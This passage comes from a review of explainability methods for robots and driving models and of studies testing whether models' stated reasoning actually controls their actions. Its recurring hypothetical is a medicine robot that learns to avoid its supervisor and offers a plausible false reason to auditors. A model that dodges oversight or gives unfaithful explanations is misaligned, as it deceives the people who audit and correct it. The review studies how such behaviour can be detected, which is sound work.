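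- The system explains its planning choices, including the alternatives it considered, its reasons for preferring one, and what it expected from each.
- It reports the actions it carried out, in as much detail as the question needs, and relates them to its goals, plans and inferences.
- It explains how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request, it also suggests what would have been better in hindsight and what it would have done in other situations.
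- It puts all this in concepts that people use, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

Suppose the medicine robot delivers insulin nine minutes late. A report of its actions would state that the robot waited at lift 2 for six minutes and then took lift 3. An explanation of the planning choice would add that the robot had expected lift 2 to save a minute. An explanation of the departure from the plan would add that lift 2 never came, that the robot stopped waiting after a fixed limit, and that a shorter limit would have got the insulin there sooner. Because the explanation must use human concepts, the investigator reads "lift 2" rather than the number of a node in a graph.

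Most of these answers depend on records the robot has to make at the time. Langley and colleagues therefore call for a design that includes a way to represent choices and the criteria behind them, an episodic memory that stores these along with what happened, and a way to find the relevant parts when someone asks. The memory has to include the options the system considered and rejected during planning, which most programs discard as soon as they have a plan.

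In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities. They also warned that a system could have all four and still perform poorly, so they wanted tests of quality, such as whether questioning the system helped people predict its behaviour. Their list is most useful to the investigator, and the engineer who reviews plans can use the part about planning choices. It is less useful to the live supervisor because it doesn't require the system to offer information before anyone asks.

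### Planners solve the problem again

A planner can answer a contrastive question by working out what plan it would produce under the user's alternative. In the process Krarup and colleagues describe, the system turns the user's question into a constraint, such as "the route must use the short corridor", and adds it to the original planning problem. The same planner solves this hypothetical problem, and the user compares the new plan with the old one.

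In the earlier corridor example, where each person counted as 10 seconds, the robot chose the long corridor, with a total of 120. The nurse asks why it didn't take the short one. When required to use the short corridor, the planner returns a total of 140. The explanation is that the short corridor would have saved 30 seconds of travel but added 50 in penalties for passing five more people. An engineer can check each of these numbers.

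The planner can also calculate what would have changed its decision. The short corridor takes 80 seconds to travel, so the planner chooses it if 80 + 10n is less than 120, where n is the number of people in it. The robot would have taken it with three people or fewer. If a ceiling camera shows that only two people were there, the engineer knows to check the robot's perception and doesn't need to change the penalty.

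The foil can also be the absence of an action. In a warehouse example from Krarup and colleagues, two robots move pallets between six shelves arranged in a loop. A user doubts that one robot, Jerry, should drive from shelf 4 to shelf 5 on its way to shelf 6. The planner bans that move and solves the problem again. With the example's travel times, Jerry's original route takes 9 time units and the other way around the loop takes 16. The user can accept this or keep adding constraints until satisfied.

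Sometimes the imposed plan is better than the original, because planners with limited time often return a workable plan that isn't the best one, and a user who knows the building may spot an improvement. Krarup and colleagues allow for this, and for users who reject every plan the planner offers. For a safety engineer, a question that produces a better plan is more useful than one that confirms the original, because it reveals a weakness before the robot moves.

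The comparison can also mislead. Krarup and colleagues point out that their explanations can't show how the planner reached its plan. Suppose the planner ran out of time and never evaluated the short corridor. When the nurse asks about it, the system plans a route through it and reports a total of 140, against 120 for the original route. She will conclude that the robot had compared the two routes and rejected the short corridor, but the system made the comparison only after she asked. The numbers are correct, but an engineer who wants to know whether the search is thorough enough needs a record of the search.

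Both plans also rest on the same model of the world. If the model wrongly shows a corridor as empty, both plans will rely on that error. The method requires the user and the planner to share a vocabulary, so a user cannot ask the planner to keep away from drip stands if the planner has no symbol for them. When the planner finds no plan under the new constraint, there may be none, or the search may have run out of time or memory.

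### Belief-desire-intention agents trace the action up a tree

A belief-desire-intention agent usually chooses among plans that people wrote in advance. These plans form a tree, with a goal at the top, smaller goals below it, and actions at the bottom. At some points in the tree, the agent has to do everything on the next level down. At others, it picks one of several options, each of which may have a condition attached.

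*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. The agent can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can also get decent free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or buy good coffee from a shop if it has money. The agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone then asks why it picked up its own card.

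To answer, the program climbs the tree from that action and collects three kinds of item. Desires are the goals it passes on the way up, here the wish for kitchen coffee. Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. In this example, the beliefs are that the agent has its own card, that a staff card is available, and that Ann is not in her office. Valuings are preferences, which the program infers wherever the agent passed over an available option. The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee and its own card to a colleague's. These six items make a long explanation for an action as simple as picking up a card.

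If the person asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, four of the six items drop out of the explanation. Both cards serve the same plan for kitchen coffee, so nothing above the point where the two options divide can explain the choice between them. The program omits any goal shared by the action and the foil (the alternative the person asked about), and keeps the point of division. The remaining two items are that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. Winikoff tested this on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten items, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew as the full one got longer.

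A filter this strict depends on having the right foil. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation addressed why the robot didn't toss the pancake instead, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. When the question doesn't state a foil, the program can keep every item that is relevant to at least one possible foil, but this makes the answer longer.

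*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) gives the example of a robot that a user asks to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but, oddly, drives to the dishwasher first. To explain this, the program collects the conditions of the current plan and of the plans above it in the tree: the cup is used, the dishwasher door is closed, and the robot's hand is empty. It then looks ahead for the first action that will change one of these conditions, which is opening the door. The robot can then say that it is going to the dishwasher to open it, because the door is closed and its hand is still free.

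Wang and colleagues' program also decides when to give an explanation. It keeps a list of the actions that a user would expect after each action, explains any action that isn't on the list, and then adds it. Users therefore don't get the same explanation each time the dishwasher is closed. This rule would work poorly for a supervisor, because a strange and harmful action would be explained once and then count as expected. That matters less in the simulated household where they tested the program.

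Beliefs are usually the most valuable part of an explanation for an auditor. If the medicine robot explains that it took lift 3 instead of lift 2 because lift 2 was out of service, the auditor can check lift 2. Valuings are less informative. A robot that has learned to avoid its supervisor could truthfully report that it preferred the detour to the main corridor, which the auditor could already see. Winikoff notes that designers can make such answers more precise by recording in the tree how each option affects the things the agent values. In this example, someone would have to think of including "chance of being stopped" among those effects.

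The tree also can't show where a belief came from. "No person ahead" appears as the same symbol whether the laser scanned an empty corridor or the tracking software deleted a patient who had stepped behind a trolley.

### Goal-driven autonomy explains a surprise

An agent may also need an explanation for its own use when the world doesn't behave as its plan predicted. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) tested such an agent, called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), in a Navy training simulation. They call the approach goal-driven autonomy. Unlike in ordinary replanning, the agent may change what it is trying to achieve as well as how.

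In the process Sado and colleagues describe, the planner produces a sequence of actions together with expectations, statements of what should be true as the actions proceed. A controller carries out the plan and compares each observation with the expectations. When it finds a mismatch, it looks for an explanation. The model of the world or the perception may be wrong, or a hidden factor may be at work. ARTUE looks for the hidden factor by abduction, that is, by finding an assumption that would make the surprising observation follow from the agent's existing knowledge. It then forms new goals to suit the explanation and decides which of its goals to pursue.

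The medicine robot could work this way. It sends its badge code to a ward door and expects the door to open within five seconds, but the door stays shut. Its model contains two events that would explain this, a faulty badge reader and a fire alarm, which locks that door. A faulty reader would affect only one door, and the robot has just seen a second door fail to open, so it assumes there is a fire alarm. It suspends the delivery and adopts the goal of clearing the corridor so people can get out. If asked why it stopped delivering the insulin, it can report the expectation, the mismatch, the assumed alarm and the new goal.

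This comes closest to what Langley and colleagues want when events depart from the plan, because the system has to produce most of the account in order to act. Molineaux and colleagues found that each part of ARTUE, including the explanation part, contributed to its performance. Removing that part would therefore make ARTUE behave worse, which is some evidence that the explanation affects its actions. In the designs above, a programmer could remove the explanation routine without changing the robot's behaviour.

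But the explanation is a guess about the world. The agent can choose only among the hidden causes in its model, and several of them may fit. If a power fault has disabled both doors, the robot will clear the corridor for a fire that doesn't exist while a patient waits for insulin. Such a robot should probably tell a supervisor what it has inferred before it abandons a delivery, because a wrong inference would give it the wrong goal.

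The method also depends on a mismatch between what the robot expects and what it observes. The robot that pushes aside a drip stand has expectations only about its own position and the time, so it detects no mismatch and explains nothing.

*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) proposes that goal-changing agents use one kind of planning to form goals, refine them and revise them after a mismatch. This planning breaks large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches actions. Auditors could benefit if a change of goal then leaves the same sort of record as a change of route.

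### Learned policies can split their expected reward

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no tree of goals, but many such policies use an estimate, usually written Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. If Q is 8 for corridor A and 7 for corridor B, the robot takes A, but the two numbers don't explain why A is better.

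Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, make the estimate readable by splitting the reward into named parts. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, the designer does this before training begins, so that the reward is a sum of terms with a meaning, such as time, battery use and closeness to patients. The network then learns a separate estimate for each part, and these add up to the total:

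Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_battery(s, a) + Q_closeness(s, a)

To explain why the robot chose corridor A over corridor B, the program subtracts B's estimates from A's, part by part. Researchers call the result a reward difference explanation.

| Part of the reward | A minus B |
|---|---|
| Time | +3.0 |
| Battery | +0.5 |
| Closeness to patients | −2.5 |
| Total | +1.0 |

Corridor A is faster and slightly easier on the battery, but it takes the robot closer to patients. Such a table gets long when it has many parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also look for a minimal sufficient explanation. Its core is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 2.5, which the 3.0 for time outweighs by itself and the 0.5 for the battery does not. The shortest sufficient reason for choosing A is therefore that it saves time.

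An auditor who believes the robot should accept a slower trip to keep its distance from patients can see from this that closeness has too little weight, and can estimate how much to increase it. If the designers multiply the closeness term by w, the total becomes 3.5 − 2.5w, which is negative when w exceeds 1.4. Raising the weight by just over 40% would therefore make the robot prefer B in this situation. This figure is only a starting point, because retraining with the new weight would also change what the robot does later in the trip, and so change all three estimates.

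For safety work, the display should include both the advantage that decided the robot's choice and the largest disadvantage the robot accepted. The shortest reason, "It was faster," is true and sufficient, but it leaves out the one number that would worry a nurse.

Developers can use the same split while building the robot. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds it to a broad class of training methods, so developers can see from the separate estimates what a policy has learned about each part of its reward. If the closeness estimate stayed near zero throughout training, an engineer would know the robot had learned almost nothing about patients, whatever its overall score.

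The method can report only on the parts of the reward that the designer separated, so if the reward has no term for drip stands, the explanations will not mention them. The estimates are also learned and may be wrong. They hide timing too, because, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) points out, such estimates compress the whole future into one figure. The −2.5 could come from one dangerously close pass in the next two seconds or from 25 harmless ones over the next ten minutes. A supervisor would stop the robot in the first case and let it carry on in the second. The paper proposes explaining an action by its expected outcomes at successive times instead.

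An auditor can still study a policy from outside if nobody split the reward before training. Montese and her collaborators use records of a system's behaviour to build a graph of situations, with the observed probability of each action and of what follows it. An analyst then proposes a desire, such as letting patients cross, and calculates how likely the system is to fulfil it from a given situation. Suppose the medicine robot brakes 80% of the time when a patient approaches the crossing, and braking stops it in time in 90% of those cases. If the robot has no other way to yield, the probability that it fulfils the desire is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the analyst can explain a stop by saying that the robot had a strong intention to let the patient cross.

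Montese acknowledges that this figure mixes what the system tends to choose with what it is able to do. On a wet floor, where braking works only half the time, the value falls to 0.40 although the robot brakes just as often. She therefore compares the value with the highest one the robot could reach by always choosing the best action, which is 0.90 on the dry floor and 0.50 on the wet one. The robot reaches 80% of the maximum in both cases, so its willingness to give way hasn't changed. The larger difficulty is that the analyst has to propose the desires, and one who never thinks of "avoid the supervisor" will find some other intention that fits the same detour.

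### Stated reasoning in vision-language-action models

Some vision-language-action models write their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. As the medicine robot approaches a corner, such a model might write, "A patient with a walking frame is ahead on the left. Keep right and slow down." It then outputs the steering and speed commands. Nobody has to build a tree or split a reward to produce this text, and a supervisor needs no training to read it.

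The ability to explain actions comes from the training data. Developers start with demonstrations that pair camera images and an instruction with recorded movements. They add text that describes the objects in view, the plan and the next step. People can write this text, but when there are many thousands of demonstrations, developers often have another model write it after the movements have taken place. The robot's model then learns to predict the text and the movements together.

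In use, the model produces the text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Usually, the finished text then becomes part of the input for generating the movements. The text can therefore affect what the robot does, but it may not, because the network also receives the camera image and may have learned to choose movements from the image alone. Other designs produce the text alongside the movements or after them, so the text can't have caused the movement it describes.

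Writing an explanation also takes time. If the model produces 30 tokens a second and each explanation needs 60, writing one takes two seconds, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres. Developers can shorten the explanations, leave them out during operation, or update them less often than the movements. With less frequent updates, the supervisor may be reading about a corridor that the robot has already left.

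A model trained in this way has learned what a person or another model would write about a similar scene. Its text therefore tends to be fluent and sensible, but it can be sensible even when the movement isn't, because training rewards matching the written examples and doesn't check what the network actually used. Montese raises a similar doubt about language models inside agents. She argues that learning to predict the next word limits how far anyone can rely on a causal link between the models' inputs and the reasons they output. She leaves open whether a reliable explanation is always possible for such agents. Researchers can test the link between text and movement by altering the text and observing the movement.

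Text the model wrote before the movement also differs from its answer to a later question. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't wait at the corner, the model can easily generate a reply, even though it may have written nothing about waiting before the robot moved. The model generates that reply after the event, from whatever information it still has. An investigator should store the two texts separately and label them, since only the earlier one could have influenced the action.

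### HEXAR and explanation by module

A working robot usually combines several of these designs, so a method that suits its route planner may be useless for its speech software. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each part of the robot its own explainer. A selector passes the user's question to the explainer most likely to be able to answer it. The system reads information the robot already produces, so developers can add it without rebuilding the robot.

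Love and colleagues installed it on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a studio apartment. Five parts of the robot got explainers, and each works in a different way:

- For the task planner, a language model reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step.
- For navigation, a language model reads a cleaned-up version of the navigation logs.
- For asking people for help, a causal model works out what would have had to be different for the request to succeed.
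- For speech, a fixed template reports that an utterance ran past its time limit.
- For recommending pizzas, a standard method for classifiers ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice.

The selector first checks whether the last plan was invalid or any step failed. If so, it calls the explainer for the part that failed. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

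To test this, the researchers created 20 situations with a known cause, such as a robot that can't drive because it is still plugged into its charger. They ran each situation with three versions of the instruction and asked three questions about each run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones. This produced 180 explanations. They compared HEXAR with a single language model given all the same information, and with a version that ran all five explainers and merged their answers. An explanation counted as accurate if it contained the true cause and nothing false.

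| | Found the true cause | Contained something false | Accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All five explainers merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| Single language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

The merged version nearly always found the cause, but about a third of its answers also included something false. When the robot hadn't brought the coffee because it was on its charger, the merged version correctly gave that reason but wrongly added that the robot's plan had also been at fault. An engineer who believed this would have tried to repair a planner that worked. More information made these explanations worse, at least with the fairly small language model that Love and colleagues used so that everything could run on the robot owner's hardware.

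The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the remaining case, a user asked why the robot hadn't gone to the living room to deliver a book. The planner had left out a step, but the question sounded like one about navigation, so the selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied, "I do not have enough information to answer this question." This failure is at least safe, because it doesn't lead the engineer to look for the fault in the wrong component.

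These results are good, but the setting was easy because the researchers caused each problem themselves and scored the answers against one known cause, while real accidents often have several. A selector that stops at the first failed step could miss a deeper fault in a step that appeared to succeed. Three of the paper's authors judged the answers, although they didn't know which system had produced each one, and they rarely disagreed. Love and colleagues also note that the explanations can only be as good as the information the robot makes available. If the tracking software doesn't record that it has dropped a patient from its list, HEXAR lacks the information to explain the collision.

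The approach also requires a robot with separate modules. Love and colleagues argue that modular designs remain essential because the signals passed between modules, such as a planned path, help people understand the robot. If a manufacturer replaces the planner and navigation software with one network that turns images into movements, there is no planned path to read, and two of HEXAR's five explainers lose their source of information.

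## Whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose the medicine robot writes, "A patient is ahead, so I am slowing down," and then slows down. The patient may be the reason, or the robot may slow down at that corner on every trip and have learned separately to write sensible sentences about patients. The text and the movement look the same in both cases. Observers can tell them apart when a patient stands in a stretch of corridor where the robot normally drives fast, because a robot that slows down only for the corner may write the sentence there without slowing down.

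### Faithful, plausible and useful reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the action, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The robot that avoids its supervisor, for example, does so because trips past the supervisor often end early. An explanation that gave this reason would be faithful, though a nurse might find it hard to believe. If the robot said instead that it prefers quiet corridors to avoid disturbing patients, its explanation would be plausible but false. Readers may trust fluent text more than they should, so an auditor who judges explanations by plausibility could easily accept the false one.

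*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both properties from functional reasoning, which is reasoning that improves performance. For instance, training a network to describe patients might make it better at detecting them, even if the sentence it writes on a given trip doesn't affect its path.

Researchers looked for a link between driving performance and the quality of reasoning in Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that write a short explanation before planning a path. They compared a version trained on demonstrations with one also trained with reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's. The version trained with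 reinforcement learning often planned the better path even where its explanation was unchanged or worse. Its steering improved most reliably where its explanation had also improved, so there was some link between the two. The samples were split across several categories, which leaves little evidence for any one of them, but they do show that a model's driving can improve even when its explanations don't.

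### Changing the reason and watching the action

A more direct test checks whether the stated reason affects the planned path. The researcher has the model write its reasoning and plan a path, then edits the reasoning and has the model plan again from the same camera images, speed history and random seed. If changing "keep right" to "keep left" doesn't change the path, the stated reason wasn't controlling it.

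Any change to the text can disturb a network slightly, even one that preserves the meaning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore subtract the effect of a harmless rewording:

Δ = d(edited) − d(reworded)

Each d is the average distance between the path planned from the altered text and the path planned from the model's own text, in the same scene. Suppose the medicine robot's path moves 30 centimetres when "keep right" becomes "keep left". If it also moves 25 centimetres when "keep right" becomes "stay on the right-hand side", Δ is only 5 centimetres, and most of the movement came from the new wording. If the rewording moves the path only 2 centimetres, Δ is 28 centimetres, and most of the movement came from the change in meaning.

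Checking only whether the text and the action agree is a weaker test than an intervention, though it would take less work. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains that even a fully consistent chain of reasoning could be an explanation made up after the fact. Only an intervention can show that the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

The causal test can be misleading too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that when a model has several routes to the same answer, its reasoning can appear to have no effect. If the camera image and the sentence about the patient would each be enough to slow the robot, the robot still slows when the sentence is deleted. A large Δ is therefore good evidence that the text matters, but a small Δ shows only that the text made little difference in those scenes.

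### Four driving models under the test

Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, ran this test on AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. Alpamayo-R1 had learned from demonstrations, and Alpamayo-1.5 had received reinforcement learning as well. The scenes came from two collections of real driving, 799 from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV. The researchers made five kinds of edit:

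- Delete: remove the reasoning.
- Filler: replace it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- Swap: insert the decision from another scene.
- Mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision, so that moving left around a truck on the right becomes moving right around a truck on the left.
- Negate: use a fixed template to reverse the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the way is clear.

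For scale, they measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. The table gives the average effect of each edit as a share of that distance, after subtracting the effect of rewording.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
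| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having some text in the usual place mattered more than its content. Reversing the decision in ORION's text moved its path no more than a harmless rewording did. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning had almost no effect on its path, but all three changes to the reasoning's meaning moved it. The largest effect, from the mistake edit, was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

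Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasoning and driving is weak. The results for AutoVLA and ORION support this. For Alpamayo-1.5, the conclusion depends on whether the effect of editing the reasoning is measured in metres or compared with the effect of blanking the cameras, which removes everything the model can see. The mistake edit moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and 2.09 metres at its end, which is more than enough to put a car in the wrong part of a lane. The measure also records only how far the path moved, not whether the movement matched the new text. Many edits also contradicted the images. A car should not follow text telling it to steer towards a truck visible to its cameras, so some of the weak response may be desirable.

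The researchers also tested whether the reasoning depends on the scene. They took objects that a model had named as relevant to its action, erased them from the camera frames, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA, and discarded edits that left visible traces such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights. The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, but the new path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move right around a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but it planned nearly the same path. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the outputs and do not give a rate.

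### Stated direction on a curved road

The most striking result comes from a test that required no edits. It compared the direction a model wrote that it would go, left or right, with the side of the car's starting line on which its planned path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its words in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance.

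But the endpoint of a path depends on the shape of the road as well as the driver's actions. Alpamayo-1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so at 10 metres per second its path is 64 metres long. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, the road shifts sideways over that distance by about 64² / (2 × 500) = 4.1 metres. If the road bends right and the car moves half a metre to the left within its lane to pass a parked van, its path ends about 3.6 metres to the right. The endpoint test counts this as a contradiction, although the car's movement matched its stated reason. Foutter and colleagues gave their own annotation model a warning that on a curving road a path sweeps sideways even when the car keeps its lane, so the size of the offset is no evidence of a manoeuvre.

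Most of Alpamayo's stated directions may be small movements within a lane, like the examples Manalu and colleagues print. If so, and if bends to the left and right are about equally common, a model that always followed its stated directions would score near 50%. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended 7.06 metres apart at the median, which suggests that many of them were turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a fair measure.

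Manalu and colleagues also report that Alpamayo-1.5's left and right paths ended only 0.01 metres apart at the median. Bends in the road could still hide a real difference here. Left and right bends should roughly cancel out, but there are only about 78 scenes on each side. If the road scatters the endpoints by 4 metres, the difference between the two medians has a standard error of about 0.8 metres, so the test could easily miss a real separation of one metre. The result isn't good evidence that Alpamayo's words and steering are unrelated, but it is a reason to repeat the test with offsets measured from the centre of the lane. The text edits don't have this problem, because they compare two paths on the same road.

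AutoVLA's high score should be read with similar caution. Its text and its path usually agreed, but changing the text hardly changed the path. One likely explanation is that both follow the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives. An auditor who checked only for agreement would rate AutoVLA as the more trustworthy model, although its path depended less on its text.

### Five checks that a made-up reason can pass

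Agreement is still worth checking, because disagreement shows that something is wrong. Foutter and colleagues break the check into five parts, which for the medicine robot would be:

- The description of the scene fits the image: there really is a patient with a walking frame on the left.
- The justification follows from the description: she needs room, so the robot should pass on the right.
- The decision follows from the justification: keep right and slow down.
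- The movement carries out the decision: the robot does keep right and slow down.
- The movement also fits the justification directly: the robot leaves her enough room.

The fifth check catches a robot that obeys the label "keep right" but moves over by only a few centimetres.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a perfectly faithful model would pass all five checks, provided the judge makes no mistakes. They define a model as perfectly faithful if each step depends only on the one before it and the action depends only on the final decision. Every step must then be traceable to the earlier ones, so a failed check rules out faithfulness in this strict sense. Passing does not prove faithfulness, because one part of the robot's network could choose the movement from the image alone while another part writes a correct description of the scene and of a sensible response. If the movement is also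 sensible, the model passes all five checks even though the text had no influence on the movement. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

They then used the checks for training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 examples as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample that people also labelled, it agreed with the human majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. A smaller model called Pinocchio learned from these labels and supplied part of the reward while a driving model trained. On about 20,000 German scenes, after training on American ones, the share of outputs that passed all five checks was

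- 27.7% before reinforcement learning;
- 43.4% after training for accurate paths alone;
- 57.5% after training that also rewarded reasoning similar to an expert's;
- 61.4% after training with Pinocchio.

The average distance from the human driver's path was slightly larger with Pinocchio (4.32 metres) than with training for accuracy alone (4.17 metres). Most of Pinocchio's advantage over the expert-reasoning reward came from the two checks that compare text with movement. It did worse on the two checks of the scene description.

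Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged these results, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. To test whether the training helped in rare situations, Foutter and colleagues inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded for the right reason in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 4.6% (about three). The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

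### A hazard in the network but not in the plan

A driving model can describe a hazard correctly and still drive into it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in Alpamayo-1.5 to find out whether the network doesn't register the obstacle, can't plan a safe stop, or registers the obstacle and can plan a stop but fails to connect the two.

To test the first possibility, they built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the network's internal representation of the images, with a score of 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied, though many plans included braking that came too late.

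To find out what controlled the car's plan, researchers removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 clips of ordinary driving. Removing the record of the car's own recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the reasoning text changed it least. The model seems to plan mainly to continue at about its current speed, which is a good guess on most roads most of the time.

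In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Two details make this weaker evidence that the plan ignores the stated reasoning. Cercola and colleagues point out that turning the vehicle also changed the image, and they report that most plans at 8 metres already braked nearly to a stop, so the text could shorten them only slightly.

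The failure persisted when the model could replan as it approached. In simulations based on recorded drives, the researchers made a car in front stop. In the 24 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid a collision, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second and hit the car in 13. The researchers then gave the path generator the car's exact position and a mathematical penalty for passing a safe stopping point, without changing the network's weights, and the model avoided a collision in all 24 scenes. The network could therefore plan a safe stop, but it lacked the connection between what it had registered and what it planned.

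All these hazards were simulated, so the results don't show how often such a car would crash on real roads. They still matter to anyone auditing one, because a supervisor who reads "stopped vehicle ahead, so I will stop" learns that the model registered the vehicle but can't assume that the car will stop. Checking the text against the planned path while the car is running could reveal the mismatch in time.

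### Evidence that reasoning steers the car

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable result with the same model. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 was about to turn left at a yellow arrow but wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted text that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, the planned path slowed towards the stop line.

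To do this automatically, they trained a separate model to estimate, while Alpamayo was still writing its reasoning, whether the finished text would be correct. When the estimate was low, the system favoured words more likely to lead to a correct text. The share of reasoning that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. Of 300 difficult simulated drives, the number with a collision fell from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%). Only the reasoning text changed, so it must have influenced the driving.

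The choice of drives doesn't easily explain the improvement. Karnik and colleagues picked the 300 drives in which the original model had strayed furthest from the human driver's path, and the worst results usually improve on a second attempt. But choosing the best of four ordinary reasoning texts on the same drives left the collision rate at 15.33%. Across all 888 drives, the improvement was much smaller, with the collision rate falling from 16.22% to 15.32%, and was not statistically significant.

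Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) also describe Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning as strongly causal in *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory. They add that the influence of Alpamayo's text depends on how prominent the relevant things are in the image. ORION's words agreed best with its actions but had no causal role, which fits the KAIST results.

### Why the results differ

The studies of Alpamayo-1.5 differ more in their conclusions than in their findings, which are all compatible with the text having a real but modest influence on the path. Karnik and colleagues' system more than doubled the number of statements about braking in the difficult drives, from 2,701 to 6,066, but the average amount by which the car exceeded the human driver's speed fell only from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second.

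Part of the remaining difference comes from the edits. Manalu and colleagues mostly changed the text so that it no longer fitted the scene and the images contradicted it, whereas Karnik and colleagues made the text fit better, so the images supported it. Time probably matters as well. A single plan may shift by less than a metre, but in a simulated drive the model repeatedly writes new reasoning and replans, so small shifts can add up to enough to avoid a collision. In Cercola and colleagues' scenes, the car's recent speed was a strong competing influence, and a slight tendency to brake earlier wasn't enough to overcome it.

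Two studies of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls robot arms, show even more clearly how much depends on inputs other than the reasoning. Karnik and colleagues corrected this model's reasoning too, which raised the accuracy of its claims about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%. In a further 100 runs, it succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning, and none of these differences was statistically significant. When it wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

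Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, gave the same model ten tasks set in one scene, so the model could not tell from the image which task to do. With nothing altered, it succeeded in 97.3% of runs. When they changed the object named in the instruction and the model reasoned from that wrong instruction, success fell to 11.5%. They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model would have written for the right one. Success rose to 59.3%, with gains on all ten tasks.

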